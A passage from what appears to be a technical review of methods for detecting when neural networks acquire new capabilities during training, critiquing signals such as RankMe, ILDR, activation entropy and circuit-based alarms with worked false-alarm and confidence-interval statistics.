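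| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| No acquisition | 49.75 | 945.25 | 995 |
| Total | 54.5 | 945.5 | 1,000 |

On average, there are about 5 true alarms and 50 false ones, so only 9% of the alarms are correct. In general, if a share π of checkpoints are acquisitions, the alarm's sensitivity is s and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of correct alarms is

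sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for half of the alarms to be correct. The activation-based monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built for misalignment had a 1.8% miss rate and a 2.0% false-alarm rate. Even those rates would give about 5 true alarms and 20 false ones here.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The alarm in the table is right at 95% of checkpoints, but an alarm that never goes off is right at 99.5%. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 for an acquisition, 0 otherwise), gives a better comparison. Lower scores are better. Always predicting the base rate of 0.5% scores 0.0050. Treating an alarm as a certain acquisition and silence as certainly no acquisition scores 0.050, ten times as high. Reading an alarm as a 9% chance of an acquisition and silence as a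 0.03% chance scores 0.0046, so the alarm adds some information, but only slightly improves on the base rate alone.

Requiring several alarms in a row may remove few false alarms, because weights change gradually and a statistic that is unusually high at one checkpoint will probably be high at the next. If errors at different checkpoints were independent, only about one ordinary checkpoint in 8,000 would be the last of three consecutive false alarms. But the 50 false alarms might come as ten groups of five, and requiring three in a row would remove none of them. Researchers can count each group as one alarm, as long as they decide how to form the groups before the test.

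### What 24 successes out of 24 can establish

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty, even when every result is a success. In Xu's experiments, changes in the spectral gap preceded grokking, in a weak sense, in 24 of 24 runs. To find the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, we look for the success rate p at which 24 successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

p²⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/24) ≈ 0.858.

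The interval therefore runs from about 86% to 100%, so the signal could still miss one run in seven. Raising the lower end to 95% would require 72 successes with no misses, and raising it to 99% would require 368.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If an alarm never goes off in six control runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 46%. In the fifty language models, both of the failing runs had forked paths and none of the other 48 did. If we treat the fork as an alarm, the interval is 16 to 100% for the share of failures it detects and 0 to 7% for its false-alarm rate. These intervals are too optimistic, because van der Wal and colleagues defined the states using these same finished runs.

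These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Runs on the same task with different seeds often behave alike, so they provide less evidence about a new task than the same number of independent runs would. Suppose 24 runs covered six tasks, with four seeds each, and the four seeds for each task always gave the same result. For predicting the result on a seventh task, the runs would count as only six independent successes, and the interval would run from 54 to 100%.

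## Whether the signals come before the capability

Several researchers have measured more than one signal on the same training runs, so differences in task and model can't distort the comparison. Billa ran the broadest comparison, training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a bit string, addition, remainders (x mod p) and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and Billa counted a level as acquired when accuracy was at least 50% at three consecutive checkpoints.

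The main signal was RankMe, the entropy formula for effective rank applied to activations. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model, stacked the final layer's activations into a table, and computed its effective rank. In the smallest model, Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on the three hardest tasks: addition, remainders and multiplication. The comparison covers eight of their nine levels because this model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers.

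| Measure | Changed before acquisition | Seconds per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Gradient covariance rank (variety among gradients) | 8 of 8 | 6 |
| Gradient effective rank (variety among single-example gradients) | 3 of 8 | 85 |
| LLC | No distinct event | 11 |

Billa concludes that RankMe is the only reliable precursor, because the curvature and the gradient covariance fluctuated too much between checkpoints.

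### An alarm at step 1,000 does as well

Billa counted RankMe as a precursor if its lowest value in the first 10,000 steps came before the model acquired the task. RankMe collapsed to this low between steps 200 and 1,000 for every task and model size, and the earliest of the eight acquisitions came at step 1,600. RankMe therefore scored 8 of 8, but so would an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 of every run.

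The fixed alarm also does as well as RankMe in larger models. With all three levels of difficulty included, Billa's rates for RankMe are 100% in the three smallest models and 89% in the models with 25 and 85 million weights. Billa's claim of 100% at every size applies to the middle level. According to Billa's list of acquisition steps, the fixed alarm would have had the same rate as RankMe at each size. In the two larger models, it misses only single-digit multiplication, which they learned by steps 900 and 500.

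The training schedule may determine when the collapse happens. In all six models, the learning rate rose for the first 1,000 steps, the same period in which RankMe collapsed. Changing the length of this warm-up would show whether the timing of the collapse changes too.

Asking only which event came first favours whatever changes earliest. Gradient effective rank scored badly because it reached its minimum between steps 5,700 and 9,400, when the model had already learned several of the tasks. The LLC peaked at around step 400 and then declined steadily. It would also have scored 8 of 8 if Billa had counted that peak as a distinct event. Billa also pulled the LLC sampler back toward the checkpoint 100 times as strongly as Hoogland and colleagues did, so the estimate may reflect steepness more than degeneracy.

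A useful precursor should also predict which capability comes next. Early RankMe values separated easy tasks from hard ones, giving the right order in 93% of comparisons between the two groups, but they predicted the order within each group no better than chance. The collapse also happened for multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned that task's hardest level.

The value RankMe falls to might help identify the task. On remainder problems, it fell to about 2.0 in models of every size, which Billa links to the two directions needed to place numbers on a circle. But the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies for modular addition, and therefore about ten directions. RankMe also reached this minimum thousands of steps before the models could do the harder remainder problems, so it can't simply reflect the finished method.

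### The 49,000-step lead in Pythia

Billa looked for the same pattern in three Pythia language models. RankMe gave no advance signal on seven standard tests, which Billa attributes to the tests being easy for these models. Billa then screened seven more tests for an ability that appeared late and chose logical deduction, which requires working out an order in several steps. The model with 2.8 billion weights scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training (step 143,000).

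On the logical deduction prompts, RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, which appears to be measured from this recovery to the 24% score at step 50,000. With the 50% threshold that Billa used for the small models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps. Both leads are long mainly because the ability appeared late. RankMe also reached its lowest point within the first 256 steps on the seven standard tests, and any event that early would come long before an ability chosen for appearing late.

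The 410-million-weight model had a similar collapse in RankMe, so the collapse alone could not have shown which model would later reach 50% accuracy on logical deduction. On the same prompts, the smaller model's RankMe also reached its lowest point at step 32, at 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. Its accuracy on logical deduction peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%.

### Phases that need no particular capability

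Later changes in RankMe could be more informative than its initial collapse. In the peer-reviewed study *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured RankMe on ordinary web text in Pythia and OLMo-2 models with up to 12 billion weights. They found that RankMe collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again.

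During the growth phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose steeply around the start of the final phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both later phases. The second fall in RankMe might therefore seem to mark when the models began to recall facts.

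But Li and colleagues also produced all three phases in a small linear model that had no facts to recall. The phases appeared under cross-entropy training as long as some answers were more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than possible answers. Removing either condition eliminated the final phase. Ordinary language models meet both conditions, so we should expect a similar fall in RankMe whichever capabilities they are acquiring. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

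A measure computed over all text, such as RankMe, can also miss changes that matter for one ability. Removing the ten strongest activation directions from a Pythia model with a billion weights barely changed its SciQ accuracy, which went from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten directions lowered accuracy to 23%, about the level of guessing among four answers. The model evidently relied on many weaker directions, and a change in a few of them would have little effect on RankMe.

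The training method affects RankMe too. In a model with 8 billion weights, it rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A monitor would have to account for changes in training method before attributing a rise or fall to a new ability.

### Distances between classes

The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) groups examples' activations by correct answer, then divides the average squared distance between the groups' centres by the average squared distance of activations from their own group's centre. Suppose each activation is a single number, and one group has activations of 1 and 9 while the other has 3 and 11. The centres are 5 and 7, so the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25. If training moves the first group to 1 and 3 and the second to 9 and 11, the centres are 2 and 10, and the ratio is 64/1 = 64.

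In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) compared this ratio with other signals in a small transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. Each signal triggered an alarm when it crossed a threshold relative to its own value at step 3,000: above 2.5 times that value for ILDR, below 75% for the weight norm, and below 50% for a running average of the gradient. Golwala dated grokking from the first check at which accuracy on unseen questions exceeded 95%. The table gives the results for eight seeds.

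| Signal | Average timing of the alarm | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ILDR | 950 steps before grokking | 500 to 1,300 before |
| Weight norm | 450 steps after | 200 to 900 after |
| Running average of the gradient | 1,862 steps after | 2,300 before to 6,500 after |

Golwala also logged the entropy of the singular values of two weight matrices but set no alarm threshold for it, so the study reports no lead time for the weight spectrum.

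Compared with a fixed alarm, ILDR does better than RankMe. The eight networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, with a standard deviation of about 470 steps. Adding 950 steps to each ILDR alarm gives a forecast whose errors have a standard deviation of 250 steps. ILDR therefore provides some information about when each network will generalize, although the 950-step figure comes from the same eight runs.

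The weight norm's lag depends partly on the alarm threshold, because a gradual decline passes 90% of its starting value before it passes 75%. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, the weight norm alarm came before grokking instead of after it. That network grokked at step 20,200. The ILDR alarm came at step 5,400, a lead of 14,800 steps, and the weight norm alarm came at step 7,600, a lead of 12,600. Golwala mistakes the weight norm's lead of 12,600 steps for the step at which it changed, and so concludes that it changed about 7,000 steps after ILDR. The actual gap between the alarms was 2,200 steps.

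ILDR gave no advance warning of grokking when Golwala used more of the data for training. Its alarm came 500 steps after grokking with 40% of the data, and at the same time as grokking with 50%. Those networks grokked at about step 3,000, which is when Golwala recorded the baseline, so no alarm that depends on that baseline could have come before grokking.

The study can't provide a false-alarm rate because it included no comparison runs in which the network was unable to generalize. Even a correct alarm didn't reliably indicate how soon the network would generalize. In five runs, accuracy on unseen questions 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

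ILDR also requires held-out examples with known answers. Anyone who has these can compute the loss on them directly, but Golwala did not include that loss in the comparison. One ILDR measurement took about as long as 41 training steps, while calculating the weight norm took a tenth of a step.

### Entropy of the activations

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* is by the group that held weight norms fixed. Its signal is the entropy of the distribution of activation variance across directions, divided by the maximum possible entropy. In a layer with 128 dimensions, a value of 1 means the variance is spread equally across all directions, and 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of 128^0.609, or about 19.

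The researchers trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. In all ten, the entropy fell by more than 0.05 within a 1,000-step window before the network grokked, and the fall came an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. This lead is almost as long as the window, so how much warning the fall gives depends heavily on whether they dated it by the beginning or end of the window, which the paper doesn't make clear.

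The paper also describes 0.609 as a critical value that the entropy always crosses before a network generalizes. But 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, so some networks must have grokked above it. In a repeat with five seeds, three networks grokked above it, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654.

To test causation, the researchers mixed each example's activations with 10% of another example's throughout training. The average grokking time rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. In 30 more runs, they also rescaled the weights so the norm followed its usual course. Twenty-eight of these networks grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps.

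The norm-matched runs are good evidence that a change in the weight norm did not cause the delay, but they don't establish that the entropy did. Mixing blurs each example with one that usually has a different answer, which would probably slow learning whatever happened to the entropy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects. Mixing with unrelated examples also doesn't change the entropy directly, because it multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves each direction's share of the total the same. It can affect the entropy only by changing how the network trains.

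The fall in entropy was also a clear false alarm in one network without attention, trained on arithmetic modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but it did not generalize within 80,000 steps. The researchers suggest that this architecture is poorly suited to the general method, but the network in their own weight-norm study also had no attention and did grok. On the permutation task, their rule detected a fall in entropy before grokking in only five of ten runs.

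The entropy was still more informative about timing than the weight norm. Its distance from 0.609 explained 51% of the variance in the time remaining until grokking, compared with 7% for the norm. However, the 95% interval for a single run's forecast was about 6,000 steps either way. The much smaller headline error of about 4% applies to forecasts made one step before grokking.

### Forecasts from a known circuit

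Advance warning worked best when the researcher already knew an early part of the circuit. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Induction needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe set an alarm to go off when a first-layer head began doing this.

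The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975, and the rank correlation between the alarm step and the acquisition step was 0.977. The lead of an alarm at a fixed step would have varied by 1,750 steps across the runs. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps. A high correlation is not evidence of an early warning, because a signal that changes only as the capability appears can also put the runs in the right order.

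Howe also trained 15 networks that couldn't learn induction, either because their language had no repeated passages or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in copying repeated text, but that means testing for the capability itself.

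Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. Its 300-step forecast interval contained the acquisition step in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead between the alarm and acquisition. Howe therefore replaced the fixed lead with a ratio, placing acquisition at about 1.19 times the alarm step. This version succeeded in all five runs at another learning rate.

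The same order of events appeared in published language models. After a billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had a head that attended to the previous token, but the model could not yet copy repeated random text. The work is a single-author preprint about one capability, and Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

Howe's separate analysis of 466 grokking runs is less encouraging for weights-only signals. The weight norm gave useful warnings when the new runs resembled those Howe had used to calibrate the alarm. But when an intervention held the norm at values where ordinary networks don't generalize, the warnings' median lead time fell to zero.

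### Probes and continuous test scores

A researcher with labelled examples can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a network's activations. Billa trained probes for each task at successive checkpoints. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, the model got 43% of the answers right, while the probe identified 75% of the answer tokens. Billa takes gaps like this as evidence that the activations contain information the model can't yet use.

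But the two percentages measure different things. If its errors were independent, a model that got each digit right 75% of the time would get 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers completely right. So the model's 43% might reflect much the same knowledge as the probe's 75%. A fair comparison would score the model's own output token by token.

Probes can also learn part of the task themselves. Billa's probes scored highly on comparing numbers even when the networks were untrained. The probes also took about 146 of the study's 231 GPU-hours, while testing the models and computing RankMe at five sizes took about 7.

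Using a continuous score on an ordinary test takes much less computing. The log-probability that Billa's models gave to the right answer passed the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. In seven of the nine hard cases in the 85-million-weight model, the log-probability had passed this midpoint by the time RankMe reached its low point.

Someone monitoring a run can't calculate this midpoint, because it depends on the final score. They can watch the log-probability rise, but the rise may not indicate when the ability will become usable. In Howe's 30 main runs, small early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with when the network acquired induction. Adding a circuit measurement would help in such cases, if the researcher knows which circuit to measure.

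### When nobody has written a test

ILDR and probes need the right answers to a task, and RankMe needs examples of a task to track it, so none of them can be set up for a capability that nobody has thought of. Weights-only signals avoid this problem, but the researcher still has to decide what kind of change should trigger an alarm.

A measure that looks promising in early tests can fail in later ones. Howe tested a spectral measure that needed no labels, and at first it gave a signal 34,200 steps before generalization in grokking runs. In a confirmation test planned in advance, it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the experimental interventions rather than approaching generalization.

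Researchers can also look for unexpected abilities by running a large, varied collection of text through successive checkpoints and reading the passages where the model's predictions changed most. This requires no labels or test for a particular skill, and the passages give clues about what changed. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of fine-tuned models, this approach will miss abilities the text doesn't require, though changes in the weights could help narrow the search.

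None of these studies tested how well new capabilities can be detected from weights alone. A set-up like Billa's would allow such a test. One researcher could train some models with an extra task and others without it, then give only the checkpoints to a second researcher, who would have to work out which models had learned something extra and when.
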